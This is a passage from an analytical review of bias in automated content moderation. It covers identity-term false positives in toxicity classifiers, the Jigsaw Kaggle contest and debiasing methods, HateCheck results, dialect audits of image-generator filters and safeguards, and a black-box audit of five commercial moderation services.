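To test on real text, the team used 1.8 million comments from Civil Comments, a comment-hosting platform that closed in 2017. According to *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (2023), ten annotators rated each comment for toxicity, and more than 100 rated some comments. Raters also marked the groups mentioned in 450,000 of the comments, which caught phrases such as "same-sex marriage" that a list of terms would miss. The skew appeared in this data too, with 28.4% of comments mentioning homosexual people rated toxic, compared with 8.0% of all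 comments.

Tests on real comments showed more bias than tests on templates, and the correction helped less. The newer model did better for most groups on comments under 100 characters, where the original bias was worst. It did not improve on those mentioning Black or Asian people, and Jigsaw had added no harmless text for those terms. The two versions differed much less across comments of all lengths. In *Conversation—AI*, a set of Jigsaw slides, Vasserman calls the results "real improvement" on templates and "mixed" on real data.

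### The public competition and reweighting

In 2019 Jigsaw opened the problem to the public on Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning contests. More than 3,000 teams entered. They trained on the Civil Comments data, and each model's final score combined its overall AUC with averages of the three group measures:

Score = ¼ AUC + ¼ *M*(Subgroup) + ¼ *M*(BPSN) + ¼ *M*(BNSP)

The average *M* is a power mean, written here as in *HateXplain* (2020):

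*M*(*m*) = ( (1/*N*) Σ *m_g^p* )^(1/*p*)

In this formula, *m_g* is the measure for group *g* and *N* is the number of groups, which *Empirical Analysis of Multi-Task Learning for Reducing Model Bias* (2019) gives as nine. The *grade.py* script in *mlebench*, OpenAI's benchmark built from Kaggle contests, sets *p* to −5. A negative power gives more weight to the groups on which the model does worst. If eight groups have a BPSN AUC of 0.95 and the ninth has 0.70, the ordinary average is 0.92 but the power mean is 0.89.

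That one bad result would lower a team's final score by about 0.015, the same as the gap between fourth place (0.947) and 1,649th place (0.932) in CLIST's *Standings Jigsaw Unintended Bias in Toxicity Classification* (2019). Teams therefore had an incentive to make their models work well for every group, at least among the nine.

Vasserman reports that the winners used BERT, a language model pretrained on large amounts of text, together with "identity-aware data weighting". In ordinary training, every example counts equally towards the total error the program tries to reduce. Instance reweighting multiplies the error on example *i* by a weight *wᵢ*, so mistakes on some comments count more than others. A developer worried about over-blocking would give extra weight to harmless comments that mention a group.

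In the Wikipedia data, giving each harmless comment containing "gay" a weight of 13 would bring the weighted toxic share of comments with that word to the overall 9.7%. This corrects the same imbalance as the 3,200 extra samples without requiring new text. But the training data still has only about 270 harmless comments containing "gay", so the model may learn to recognise those comments without learning how people ordinarily use the word.

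The contest is weak evidence for reweighting specifically, because the winners changed the model and the weights together and Vasserman does not separate their effects. The scoring used real comments, which is an advantage over templates, and the BNSP term penalised models that ranked abuse of a group too low. But AUC uses no threshold, so a website can't tell from a high score how much abuse the filter would catch at the threshold the site uses.

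Reweighting and adding text also require someone to choose which groups to help. *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists* (2022) proposes a method that needs no list of groups and instead changes how the model spreads its attention over the words in a sentence.

### Why automated debiasing fell short

In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021), Zhou, Sap and colleagues tested several automatic debiasing methods on real tweets. After removing spam, they had about 32,000 toxic and 54,000 harmless tweets from the larger of the two Twitter collections in the 2019 dialect study. They sorted trigger words into neutral identity terms, slurs (including reclaimed ones) and swear words, and measured the false positive rate on tweets containing each kind.

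One method trains two models together. The first uses only how often the trigger words occur, and the second uses the whole tweet. Joint training encourages the second model to rely on features the first lacks, and the developer then discards the first. Another method keeps only a third of the training data, choosing tweets for which a model's predictions of the correct label remained uncertain during training. It leaves out "easy" tweets on the theory that a model can label them correctly by spotting a word.

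| Training | False positive rate, neutral identity terms | False positive rate, swear words | Accuracy on all tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.2% | 64.7% | 94.2% |
| With a trigger-word model | 11.2% | 44.6% | 90.4% |
| Random third of the data | 9.3% | 67.2% | 94.1% |
| Hardest third of the data | 6.3% | 62.0% | 94.5% |
| Easiest third of the data | 5.9% | 60.3% | 94.0% |

The trigger-word method cut false positives on swearing by about 20 points but did not reduce them for identity terms. The published accuracy and F1 scores imply that it also lowered recall, the share of toxic tweets caught, from roughly 94% with the ordinary model to 86%. Training on the hardest third reduced false positives on identity terms by four points and, on the same calculation, lowered recall by only about one point.

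In the easiest third of the training data, identity terms correlated more strongly with toxic labels than in the full data (0.08 against 0.04). The word-count account therefore predicts more false positives, but the model trained on that third had the fewest. It was also worse at classifying tweets with identity terms, with an F1 score of 86.8 against 89.8 for the ordinary model. Zhou and colleagues conclude that reducing an association in the data doesn't necessarily remove it from the model. The correlation was weak in these tweets to begin with, so the finding doesn't overturn what Dixon and colleagues found on Wikipedia comments, where the skew for some words was very large.

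The collection has too few harmless uses of slurs to judge any of the methods. Judging from the scores, only about 14 of the 553 tweets in this category were harmless. The ordinary model had a false positive rate of 85.7%, and most of the others did no better. The trigger-word method lowered the rate to 71.4%, a difference of two tweets.

The methods also left most of the dialect problem in place. The ordinary model's false positive rate on African American English was 16.8%, and the best automatic method lowered it to 13.7%. Zhou and colleagues reduced it further by changing labels. They used the language model GPT-3 to rewrite toxic-labelled tweets from African American English into white-aligned English, and if a classifier rated the rewritten version harmless, they relabelled the original as harmless. This changed 954 of 8,260 labels, and the researchers agreed with 84% of the changes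 in a sample of 50. The false positive rate fell to 12.7%, and F1 dropped by less than a point.

They warn against using this procedure in practice, since GPT-3 had probably seen few varieties of African American English. They recommend recruiting speakers of the dialect as annotators. A debiasing method can weaken a model's reliance on a word, but when the labels are wrong, the model scores better on the test data by repeating the mistake.

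### Reclaimed slurs, counter-speech and negation

Some trigger words and phrases are hateful in most contexts, and only the rest of the sentence makes them harmless. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) wrote tests for these cases in *HateCheck* after interviewing 21 people at organisations that deal with online hate. Several interviewees complained that moderation systems catch people who quote abuse to condemn it, a form of counter-speech.

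HateCheck has 29 tests containing 3,728 short sentences, most of them made from templates covering seven groups. Each harmless sentence is a slightly changed version of a hateful one, such as "I love immigrants" for "I hate immigrants". The researchers tested two BERT classifiers trained on the two Twitter collections from the 2019 dialect study, Perspective's "identity attack" score with a threshold of 0.5, and Two Hat's commercial tool SiftNinja. They tested Perspective and SiftNinja in December 2020 and January 2021. Every row of the table except the last gives the share of harmless sentences that each system wrongly flagged.

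| Type of sentence | BERT, first collection | BERT, second collection | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reclaimed slurs | 60.5% | 66.7% | 71.6% | 81.5% |
| Negated hate ("No Muslim deserves to die") | 87.2% | 88.0% | 96.2% | 3.8% |
| Counter-speech that quotes hate | 73.4% | 67.1% | 84.4% | 20.2% |
| Counter-speech that refers to hate | 70.9% | 70.2% | 81.6% | 20.6% |
| Neutral statements about a group | 79.4% | 41.3% | 15.9% | 0% |
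| Positive statements about a group | 78.3% | 47.1% | 46.0% | 0% |
| Recall on all hateful sentences | 75.5% | 65.5% | 89.5% | 9.0% |

SiftNinja made no mistakes on neutral and positive statements, but it missed 91% of hateful ones. It would have looked like the fairest of the four systems in a test that used only harmless statements.

Perspective did fairly well on neutral statements, which Jigsaw's correction was meant to fix, but it flagged nearly half of sentences like "I love [term]". Among sentences with reclaimed slurs, it wrongly flagged all 19 containing a reclaimed spelling of the N-word, but only about a quarter of those containing a common insult for women that some women use in a friendly way.

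Perspective was also almost equally accurate across the seven groups on the identity templates, ranging from 79.6% for Muslims to 80.8% for trans people and gay people. Comparing the groups would have shown almost no bias, even though the system flagged almost every sentence that defended a group by negating a threat.

Röttger and colleagues wrote the harmless sentences to be difficult, so these percentages are not error rates for ordinary traffic. A higher threshold would also have changed Perspective's results. Hartmann and colleagues report that later studies also found that Perspective labelled counter-speech as hateful and over-moderated reclaimed slurs. Determining whether identity terms still raise scores in current commercial services requires newer audits.

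### What templates leave out

Template sentences are short and clear. Those in HateCheck average fewer than nine words, and annotators agreed almost perfectly on their labels (0.93, where 1 is perfect), partly because Röttger and colleagues had left out contested material such as humour. Real comments ramble, refer to earlier messages and use irony, and people disagree about how to label them. The researchers warn that a good result on one of their tests rules out a particular weakness but does not establish a general strength.

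HateCheck tests for implicit hate with sentences such as "[term] belong in a zoo", and Perspective caught 85% of them. Yet Hartmann and colleagues cite work that found Perspective systematically missed implicit hate that depends on background knowledge. The zoo sentence names its target and contains a well-known insult, so a classifier needs little such knowledge to catch it. Zhou and colleagues also tested their models on 3,000 handwritten sentences. The toxic ones, such as "Cheese is made by french people who smell", contained almost no swearing. None of the models did well, including the debiased ones.

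A classifier can also make fewer errors on identity terms without becoming fairer to people who write in a dialect. Zhou and colleagues cut false positives on neutral identity terms from 10.2% to 6.3% by training on the hardest third of the data. The same model flagged 11.7% of tweets by African American authors and 6.4% of tweets by white authors, a ratio of 1.84, compared with 1.74 for the ordinary model.

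Translating the templates doesn't solve the problem for other cultures. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) covers ten languages but drops the tests for reclaimed slurs and for harmless words that look like slurs, because most of the languages have no direct equivalents. The remaining tests cover hate speech that can be expressed in much the same way in all ten languages, so a filter could pass in Arabic or Mandarin without being tested on any word that speakers of that language have reclaimed.

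## Paired tests of English dialects in image generators

Kim and Choi tested how image generators' filters treat the person writing a request, rather than the people it describes. They compared requests in Standard American English with the same requests in African American English, Chicano English (a Spanish-influenced variety from Hispanic communities in the United States), colloquial Singaporean English, Indian English and Jamaican English. If a filter blocks only one of two requests for the same picture, it must be wrong about one of them. The 2019 Twitter studies had no such matched texts.

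### One request in six varieties

The study began with 4,616 prompts in Standard American English, 2,216 of them harmful and 2,400 harmless. The harmful prompts came from *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, a safety benchmark covering 14 categories (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). The harmless ones started as captions from MS-COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs, with 400 each on animals, food, home scenes, people, landscapes and vehicles. OpenAI's language model GPT-5.4 expanded each caption into a dense list of keywords, including photographic terms such as "35mm lens". It then rewrote all 4,616 prompts in the five other varieties, producing 23,080 dialect prompts. The researchers excluded any prompt that the model refused to rewrite in even one variety, which left the most explicit categories small.

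One harmless pair of prompts asks for a photograph of an unmade bed with a laptop on it. The African American English version begins "Black an' white photo, unmade bed all messed up" and later asks for a shallow depth "o' field". NSFW-T, an openly available text filter with a threshold of 0.5, gave that version a score of 0.69 and the standard version 0.07.

No native speaker wrote or checked these prompts. The method came from Gupta, Cheung and colleagues (2025), who built *EnDive*, a set of dialect tests for language models. They showed a model three examples of a dialect and asked it to rewrite a text in the same way. Native speakers rated a sample of those rewrites above 6 out of 7 for meaning, fluency and style. But the texts were mostly exam-style questions, and few people in any community seem likely to type a list of camera settings in dialect spelling.

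Kim and Choi checked whether the dialect prompts kept their original meaning. A second language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, translated them back into standard English, and three automated scorers compared the translations with the originals. OpenAI's moderation service made the same decision on 98.9% of pairs, and a model trained to compare meanings rated 98.5% of them as the same. This is good evidence that the dialect prompts described the same scenes, but it doesn't show that their wording was natural, because a translator can recover the meaning of a clumsy imitation.

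### Three text filters

The study tested NSFW-T, OpenAI's moderation service and LatentGuard, an embedding-based prompt filter. The table gives each filter's false positive rate (FPR) on the harmless prompts and its recall on the harmful ones, calculated from the published differences.

| Variety | NSFW-T, FPR | NSFW-T, recall | LatentGuard, FPR | LatentGuard, recall | OpenAI, FPR | OpenAI, recall |
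|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 15.6% | 71.6% | 3.8% | 37.3% | 0.2% | 30.0% |
| African American | 32.4% | 88.1% | 8.1% | 52.4% | 0.1% | 26.9% |
| Chicano | 43.8% | 76.1% | 2.8% | 45.2% | 0.2% | 28.2% |
| Singaporean | 21.3% | 74.1% | 8.6% | 41.9% | 0.3% | 28.5% |
| Indian | 15.7% | 69.4% | 1.3% | 34.6% | 0.2% | 29.8% |
| Jamaican | 8.0% | 73.2% | 6.5% | 41.7% | 0.2% | 25.4% |

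NSFW-T wrongly blocked more than two in five harmless prompts in Chicano English and about a third of those in African American English. It also performed poorly on standard English, blocking 15.6% of harmless prompts about pets, meals and trains. Its false positive rate hardly changed for Indian English. For Jamaican English, the rate fell by about half and recall rose slightly, so the filter worked better on these prompts in Jamaican English than in standard English.

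Kim and Choi describe LatentGuard as "over-flagging" harmful prompts in dialect, which is a confusing name for higher recall. The filter blocked 52% of harmful prompts in dialect and 37% in Standard American English, so by this measure it protects less well against the Standard American English prompts. They are right that the filter is inconsistent, because its decisions change with the wording when the content is the same. The errors that burden dialect users occur when it blocks harmless prompts, and its false positive rate more than doubled for African American and Singaporean English.

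OpenAI's service blocked only about five of the 2,400 harmless prompts in standard English and no more than about six in any dialect. That is reassuring for ordinary requests, but prompts about subjects like pizza are easy cases, and the test included no harmless prompts on sensitive subjects such as breastfeeding or medicine. The service detected less harm in dialect, with recall falling by 3.1 percentage points for African American English and 4.6 for Jamaican English, so speakers of these varieties get somewhat less protection from harmful material in their own dialect.

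The base recall of 30% understates how well the moderation service does its intended job, because 795 of the 2,216 "harmful" prompts (36%) involve logos, cartoon characters, political figures or political metaphors. Zhang and colleagues included these because image companies raise concerns about copyright and political controversy in their usage policies. A service built to find hate, violence and sexual content has little reason to flag a company's logo, so many of these misses are not errors under its own policy. The same problem affects NSFW-T. When Zhang and colleagues added it to an image generator, the share of explicit sexual prompts that produced a harmful picture fell from 98% to 1%, but for logos it fell only from 74% to 63%.

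### Dialect, misspelling or informality

Filters often misjudge text unlike anything in their training data, so a dialect prompt might cause errors merely by being unfamiliar. Kim and Choi tried to separate the two effects with deliberate typing errors:

1. They computed the cosine similarity between the CLIP embeddings of a standard prompt and its dialect version.
2. They damaged the standard prompt by replacing, deleting or swapping random letters.
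3. They adjusted the amount of damage until the damaged prompt was about as far from the original as the dialect version was, aiming to match the similarity to within 0.005.
4. They ran the filters on the damaged prompts and averaged the results over five sets of random errors.

What they call the bias gap is the effect of dialect minus the effect of typing errors:

Bias gap = (dialect rate − standard rate) − (typo rate − standard rate)

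For NSFW-T on harmless Chicano English prompts, this difference is 28.17 − (−0.12) = 28.29 percentage points, and for African American English it is 16.76 points. Typing errors changed NSFW-T's false positive rate by less than half a point in every case, so unfamiliar spelling alone can't explain the over-blocking.

The control results were different for the other two filters. Typing errors alone raised LatentGuard's false positive rate by 2.5 to 5.2 points, which accounts for most of the rise on African American English and leaves a gap of only 1.2 points. With OpenAI's service, typing errors produced 2.8 of the 4.6 points of lost recall for Jamaican English. If the cause is unfamiliarity, the people affected are no better off, but a developer could reasonably expect training on messier text to help.

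On harmful prompts, the control probably exaggerates the role of dialect, because a typing error can garble the word that would trigger a filter. In one example, NSFW-T's score for a horror scene fell from 0.77 to 0.13 after errors in several words, including "grotesque", which the dialect version left intact. The method also measured distance with CLIP, which NSFW-T doesn't use, so two texts that are equally unusual inputs for CLIP may not be equally unusual for NSFW-T.

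A more serious gap is the lack of a control for informal style. In one Chicano English example, "little girl seated at dining table" became "lil girl sittin at the dinner table", and NSFW-T's score rose from 0.07 to 0.90. In another, a train's lights were "all glowing and stuff", and the score rose from 0.15 to 0.93. Both phrases are casual English, with none of the borrowings from Spanish that Kim and Choi list as typical of Chicano English.

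NSFW-T may be reacting to informal wording as well as dialect. In the model card, *Fine-tuned DistilRoBERTa-base for NSFW Classification*, its developer, michellejieli, says the classifier was trained on 14,317 Reddit posts to find text "considered inappropriate and unprofessional". A filter trained to catch unprofessional writing might well flag "and stuff" no matter who wrote it. Testing a third version of each prompt, in casual standard English, would show how much of the 28-point gap is due to dialect. Without that test, the safest reading is that NSFW-T penalises some informal and dialect wording, which would do more harm to people who often write that way.

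Kim and Choi use Indian English, another non-standard variety, as a further check. NSFW-T treated it much like standard English, so they argue that unfamiliar grammar alone does not explain the filters' errors. This argument is weak for the harmful prompts because the Indian English rewrites barely changed the text. Their average similarity to the originals was 0.97, compared with 0.70 for Jamaican English. Gupta and colleagues had the same problem with the method and removed near-copies. In one set of reading questions, this step discarded 60% of the Indian English versions and 8% of the African American English ones. Kim and Choi skipped it, saying that they wanted to preserve the natural distribution of dialect inputs. The harmless Indian English rewrites changed more, with an average similarity of 0.75, so the stable false positive rate is better evidence for their argument than the stable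 recall.

### Effects on the finished picture

The second half of the study ran the prompts through Stable Diffusion 1.4, a 2022 model. Both prompts in each pair started from the same random noise, so differences between the two images came from the wording. Without a safeguard, average harm scores from two image classifiers differed by less than two points between any dialect and standard English, on scales that run to 100 and 500. A third classifier detected slightly less harm in images from harmful prompts in Jamaican English and almost no change for the rest.

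The generator did not produce more harmful pictures when the request was in dialect, but dialect speakers may still get worse pictures. *DialectGen* (2025) tested 17 image and video generators on words particular to a dialect and reported drops in performance of up to 38.63% for the image models. The two results are compatible because the rewrites in Kim and Choi's examples mostly keep the nouns for what to draw, such as "pizza" and "train".

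The researchers then added two safeguards in turn. PromptGuard, by Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), adds a "soft prompt" to the end of every request. This is a short sequence of embeddings, with no equivalent in ordinary words, trained to steer the picture away from unsafe content. Safe Latent Diffusion steers noise removal away from a set of harmful concepts without changing the prompt. Neither safeguard refuses requests, so when one misfires, the user gets a different picture from the one requested.

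To count such failures on harmless prompts, Kim and Choi measured how well each picture matched the standard English text, with and without the safeguard. They counted the safeguard as interfering if CLIP similarity fell by more than 0.1. PromptGuard interfered with 20.2% of prompts in standard English, 39.7% in Indian English, 43.6% in African American English and 49.8% in Chicano English. The rates for Singaporean and Jamaican English were in the same range. Safe Latent Diffusion interfered with about 1% of standard English prompts and a slightly lower share in every dialect.

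The measure is crude, because a change of style or a worse picture overall also lowers the similarity. But raising or lowering the cut-off did not remove the gap, and the published examples show whole scenes collapsing. PromptGuard's training suggests a cause. Yuan and colleagues used 200 prompts written by a language model to train it to leave harmless requests alone. Those prompts covered the same six subjects as the audit (animals, food, people, landscapes, transport and home scenes), so the audit's standard English prompts probably resembled them closely, while the dialect prompts did not. This would also explain why even Indian English did badly here after passing the NSFW-T test.

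Safe Latent Diffusion treats dialects evenly, but it fails to stop most harmful pictures. Of the standard English pictures that were harmful without a safeguard, 61% to 85% were still harmful with Safe Latent Diffusion, depending on the classifier and the sample, compared with 7% to 14% with PromptGuard. A safeguard that changes little will treat every dialect alike, so its even treatment does not show that steering the noise is a fairer way to get the same protection.

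Both safeguards removed more harm from prompts in Jamaican English than from prompts in standard English. One classifier rated 5.5% of the Jamaican English images as still harmful under PromptGuard, compared with 14.4% for standard English. Under Safe Latent Diffusion, the shares were 54.1% and 66.4%. Kim and Choi also call this over-blocking, although safeguards are meant to block harmful prompts. They suspect that the text encoder shared by both safeguards places these prompts in an unusual part of the embedding space.

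These results all concern one old generator and two research safeguards. Kim and Choi could not inspect the pipelines of commercial services such as Midjourney, and OpenAI's moderation service is the only commercial filter in the study. The finding about that filter is therefore the most likely to matter to people using such services today, though a company may combine it with other filters that nobody outside the company has tested.

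### Bavarian and Egyptian Arabic

Since NSFW-T and LatentGuard work only in English, Kim and Choi used only OpenAI's service to test whether the pattern extends to other languages. A language model translated the prompts into Standard German and Modern Standard Arabic, then rewrote those versions in Bavarian and Egyptian Arabic. The service flagged 31.9% of harmful prompts in Standard German and 24.1% in Bavarian. It flagged 27.7% in Modern Standard Arabic and 25.2% in Egyptian Arabic. False positive rates stayed below 0.5% throughout.

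The Bavarian drop of 7.7 points is larger than any in the English test, but it is harder to interpret because the typing-error control and the back-translation check covered only the English dialects. Bavarian has no standard spelling, and the model was instructed to improvise a phonetic one, so unfamiliar spelling could explain much of the drop. Bavarian speakers would have less protection even if spelling were the cause. The comparison covers one filter and two pairs of varieties, and the researchers do not claim that it generalises.

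### Retraining with dialect examples

In the last experiment, Kim and Choi tested whether a lack of dialect in the training data could produce this kind of over-blocking. They trained new classifiers on their own prompts, using DistilBERT, the small language model on which NSFW-T is based. They held back a tenth of the prompts for testing and kept all six versions of each prompt on the same side of the split. They sorted the prompts into 12 groups, one for each combination of variety and label. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among these groups.

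The researchers kept the size of the training set fixed and varied the share in Standard American English. Ordinary training draws examples at random, so rare groups have little influence. Balanced sampling draws equally from all 12 groups when assembling each small batch, which means that the classifier sees the few dialect examples many times. GroupDRO, short for group distributionally robust optimisation, aims to reduce the error of the worst group. In this version it used balanced batches and also gave each group *g* a weight *q_g*, updated after every batch:

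*q_g* ← *q_g* × exp(0.01 × *ℓ_g*)

Here *ℓ_g* is the group's average error in the batch. After each update, the program rescales the weights so they add up to 1. A group with persistently high error gains weight, so its mistakes count for more.

The ± figures in the table are standard deviations over ten training runs. The last column is the average difference in false positive rate between each dialect and standard English.

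| Training data | Method | Worst-group accuracy | FPR gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% standard English | Ordinary | 68.2% ± 17.3 | 11.5 |
| 99.5% standard English | Ordinary | 84.6% ± 19.7 | 5.2 |
| 99.5% standard English | Balanced sampling | 90.8% ± 16.6 | 3.0 |
| 99.5% standard English | GroupDRO | 91.5% ± 17.2 | 2.9 |
| 99% standard English | Ordinary | 99.5% ± 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Equal shares of six varieties | Ordinary | 99.9% ± 0.1 | 0.0 |

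With no dialect data, overall accuracy was still 95.0%, which would have hidden the failure in the worst group. Almost all the errors were false positives on harmless dialect prompts.

Kim and Choi credit balanced sampling with most of the improvement at 99.5% and say that GroupDRO's extra step added only a marginal gain, well within the variation between runs. But ten runs are also too few to show that balanced sampling helped. Worst-group accuracy was 6.2 points higher with it, and the standard error of that difference is about 8 points if the runs were independent.

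The effect of the data is much clearer. The training set had about 4,150 prompts, so 1% is roughly 42 dialect prompts across five dialects. That was enough for ordinary training to reach 99.5% in the worst group. A real filter may be harder to correct, so it matters why this task was so easy.

The most likely explanation is that the harmful and harmless prompts differed in style as well as content. Zhang and colleagues had used language models to polish their harmful prompts into a uniform style, instructing the models to emphasise the category of harm. A list of keywords drawn from those prompts caught 92.9% of them. The harmless prompts came from a different source and were full of camera vocabulary, such as lenses, lighting and "8k". A classifier could score almost perfectly by treating that vocabulary as a sign of a harmless prompt, without learning much about harm.

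That shortcut could also have produced the over-blocking. Some dialect rewrites made a list of keywords read more like a sentence, such as one describing a girl "lookin at a white ceramic plate". A classifier trained only on standard English might misclassify such a prompt as harmful because it no longer looked like a list. If so, a few dozen examples would be enough to correct the mistake.

Kim and Choi attribute the high scores to real differences between safe and unsafe content, because they found no duplicate prompts across the training and test sets. But a check for duplicates can't detect a difference in style between safe and unsafe prompts that appears in both sets. A fairer test would pair harmless and harmful prompts that are written in the same style and differ only in the detail that makes one harmful, as HateCheck does. Without such a test, the experiment supports including dialect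 in training data, but not the claim that 42 prompts would repair a filter in use.

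## Audits of commercial moderation services and guard models

The dialect experiments covered only one commercial filter. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) audited five in *Lost in Moderation*: Amazon Comprehend, Google's Natural Language API, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator, OpenAI's moderation service and Perspective. In this black-box audit, they tested the services from the outside by sending more than five million queries and recording the outputs.

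The audit's main tests ran in March and April 2024, and repeat tests in June and July gave consistent results. The last experiment ended that August. OpenAI's model dated from March 2023 and Google's from August 2023, while Amazon and Microsoft did not disclose which models they used. The audit therefore describes filters that are now more than two years old.

### Error rates of five services

The researchers used four collections of labelled text. Civil Comments and HateXplain contain mostly explicit abuse written by people. The Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) and ToxiGen focus on implicit hate, which insults a group through stereotypes, irony or coded language rather than slurs. A language model wrote much of ToxiGen.

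Each cell in the table gives the false positive rate followed by the false negative rate, which is the share of hateful items the service missed (100% minus recall).

| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% / 8.1% | 44.2% / 20.0% | 12.9% / 25.1% | 7.2% / 51.9% |
| Google | 58.4% / 1.8% | 76.8% / 4.0% | 50.3% / 22.4% | 39.1% / 35.5% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% / 28.1% | 61.2% / 10.3% | 32.0% / 42.0% | 16.4% / 63.9% |
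| OpenAI | 17.1% / 25.6% | 41.1% / 8.9% | 9.0% / 53.4% | 3.3% / 56.0% (corrected) |
| Perspective | 3.3% / 20.9% | 42.3% / 20.6% | 21.8% / 55.0% | 1.2% / 75.4% |

The paper reports a false positive rate of 5.6% and a false negative rate of 33.2% for OpenAI on ToxiGen. Half the test sentences were hateful, so these rates imply an accuracy of 80.6%, but the same row lists 70.3%. A preliminary version, *Watching the Watchers* by Hartmann, Oueslati and Staufer (2024), gives 33.2% and 56.0%, which don't match that accuracy either. Rates of 3.32% and 56.0% reproduce the published accuracy and F1 score, so the likely cause is a misplaced decimal point. With that correction, OpenAI's service missed more than half of the implicit hate rather than a third.

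Every service except Google's missed more than half of the hateful sentences in ToxiGen, and Google's wrongly flagged 39% of the harmless ones. Part of the problem was the threshold for flagging a sentence. Perspective missed three-quarters of the hateful sentences, but it scored a random hateful sentence above a random harmless one 82.9% of the time, so an operator could have caught more with a lower threshold.

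The high false positive rates on HateXplain are harder to interpret. For each service, the auditors picked the categories that best matched the data set and used the highest score among them. The words that contributed most to false positives included "coward", "loser" and "porn". A service that flags insults or sexual language is following its own policy when it flags a post for either, even if the post is not hate speech.

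The results on Civil Comments probably overstate how well Perspective and Amazon's service perform. Jigsaw, which runs Perspective, also published that data set, and Amazon may have trained on it, according to the preliminary paper. Amazon's accuracy was 92.2% on Civil Comments and between 70% and 80% on the other three data sets.

### Differences between target groups

Hartmann and colleagues give few error rates for individual groups. They mostly report pinned AUC, calculated on a sample in which half the comments concern the group and half come from the whole data set. Jigsaw's researchers later proposed replacements for this measure, but the auditors avoided its main weakness by making each group's sample half hateful and half harmless. A service that guessed at random would score 50%. These are the results on Civil Comments:

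| Group mentioned | Amazon | Google | Microsoft | OpenAI | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 92% | 72% | 70% | 80% | 91% |
| Black | 86% | 66% | 58% | 73% | 87% |
| Disabled | 96% | 45% | 67% | 83% | 95% |
| Female | 95% | 61% | 73% | 79% | 94% |
| Jewish | 91% | 58% | 67% | 77% | 93% |
| Latinx | 95% | 73% | 64% | 87% | 98% |
| LGBTQIA+ | 85% | 60% | 60% | 72% | 86% |
| Muslim | 89% | 57% | 63% | 74% | 89% |

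Four of the five services did worst or second worst on comments about Black people, although the paper's text ranks this group as the second best served. The ranking also changes with the data set. OpenAI's service scored lowest on LGBTQIA+ people in Civil Comments (72%) and highest on them in HateXplain (95%). Results from one data set are therefore weak evidence that a service treats a particular group badly.

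Google's moderation service had the most extreme error rate, with a false positive rate on ToxiGen that reached 99% for content about Jewish or disabled people. It flagged 385 of the 400 test sentences about Jewish people, although 200 of them were harmless. If used to block content automatically at that setting, it would have blocked nearly every mention of Jewish people.

### Swapping and hiding words

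The auditors measured reliance on identity terms directly by using the template method with 34 word pairs, such as "gay" and "straight" or "Muslim" and "Christian". They made 25,738 sentence pairs from Jigsaw's templates and 9,190 from HateXplain. For each pair, they subtracted the score of the sentence about the marginalised group from the score of the other sentence. A negative result meant that the marginalised group's term produced the higher score.

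LGBTQIA+ terms had the most negative results on every service and in both sets of sentences. The average difference was −0.24 for "gay" and −0.05 for "LGBTQ+", where scores run from 0 to 1. An increase of 0.24 in its score could easily push a harmless sentence over a threshold. Amazon's service also scored terms for Muslims and Jews well above "Christian". OpenAI's service showed the least bias overall.

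Terms for Latino people often scored lower than the terms that replaced them. Hartmann and colleagues suggest that the training data contained too few attacks on this group, but the choice of replacement could also explain the gap. For instance, they replaced "Latina" with "white woman", and "white" can itself raise a score. "Being white is fun" averaged 0.33 across the services, compared with 0.24 for the same sentence with "Latinx".

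Although there are many HateXplain pairs, they are a limited test because 97% of the 4,140 sentences containing terms for Muslims were hateful, which leaves about 124 harmless ones. The templates supply many more harmless examples, but their sentences average only five words.

In another experiment, the auditors calculated how much each word contributed to an error. They used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players. A program hides different combinations of words and records how the score changes when word *i* reappears. With *f*(*S*) as the score when only the words in set *S* are visible and *n* as the number of words, the contribution is

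*φᵢ* = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *f*(*S* with *i*) − *f*(*S*) ]

where the sum runs over every set *S* that leaves out word *i*. Take an invented text of two words, "gay festival". Suppose it scores 0.05 with both words hidden, 0.60 with only "gay" visible, 0.05 with only "festival" visible and 0.50 in full. Adding "gay" raises the score by 0.55 if it comes first and by 0.45 if it comes second, so its contribution is the average, 0.50. The contribution of "festival" is −0.05.

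The number of word combinations doubles with every extra word, so the auditors analysed only the services' mistakes on ToxiGen and HateXplain. The analysis still took over a million queries, and querying Perspective and Microsoft's service took two weeks of continuous requests.

Identity terms were among the largest contributors to false positives on all five services. For OpenAI on ToxiGen, the top five contributors included "gay", "Chinese", "Muslim" and "Christians". When the services missed hate, words such as "lucky", "health" and "brave" had often lowered the score. The method explains past errors but doesn't measure how often they happen, so it supplements the swapping test.

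Google's moderation service flagged almost every harmless sentence about Jewish people in ToxiGen, but swapping religious terms changed its scores little. A likely explanation for both results is that Google's categories include topics such as "Religion & belief", "Health" and "Finance". If the auditors counted a high score on a topic as hate speech, harmless sentences about Jews or disabled people would be flagged, and changing "Jewish" to "Christian" would make no difference. The words behind Google's false positives, which include "Mormon", "Hindu", "weapon" and "tax", fit this explanation. However, it remains unproven, because Hartmann and colleagues say that the high rates persisted when they tried other combinations of categories. Anyone deploying the service would need to check which categories they had switched on.

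### Counter-speech, slurs, dialect and implicit hate

Two of the researchers then read a sample of 928 false positives and 1,086 misses and sorted them by type. The table gives the main types as shares of each service's false positives.

| Type of false positive | Amazon | Google | Microsoft | OpenAI | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral mention of a group | 20% | 18% | 27% | 15% | 6% |
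| Description of a hateful topic without endorsement | 16% | 35% | 9% | 12% | 16% |
| Harmless use of a slur or swear word | 16% | 5% | 16% | 13% | 23% |
| Counter-speech | 9% | 9% | 7% | 6% | 9% |
| Reclaimed slur | 6% | 0% | 4% | 10% | 0% |
| Dialect | 7% | 1% | 6% | 7% | 5% |
| Hateful after all, in the readers' view | 3% | 3% | 2% | 10% | 13% |

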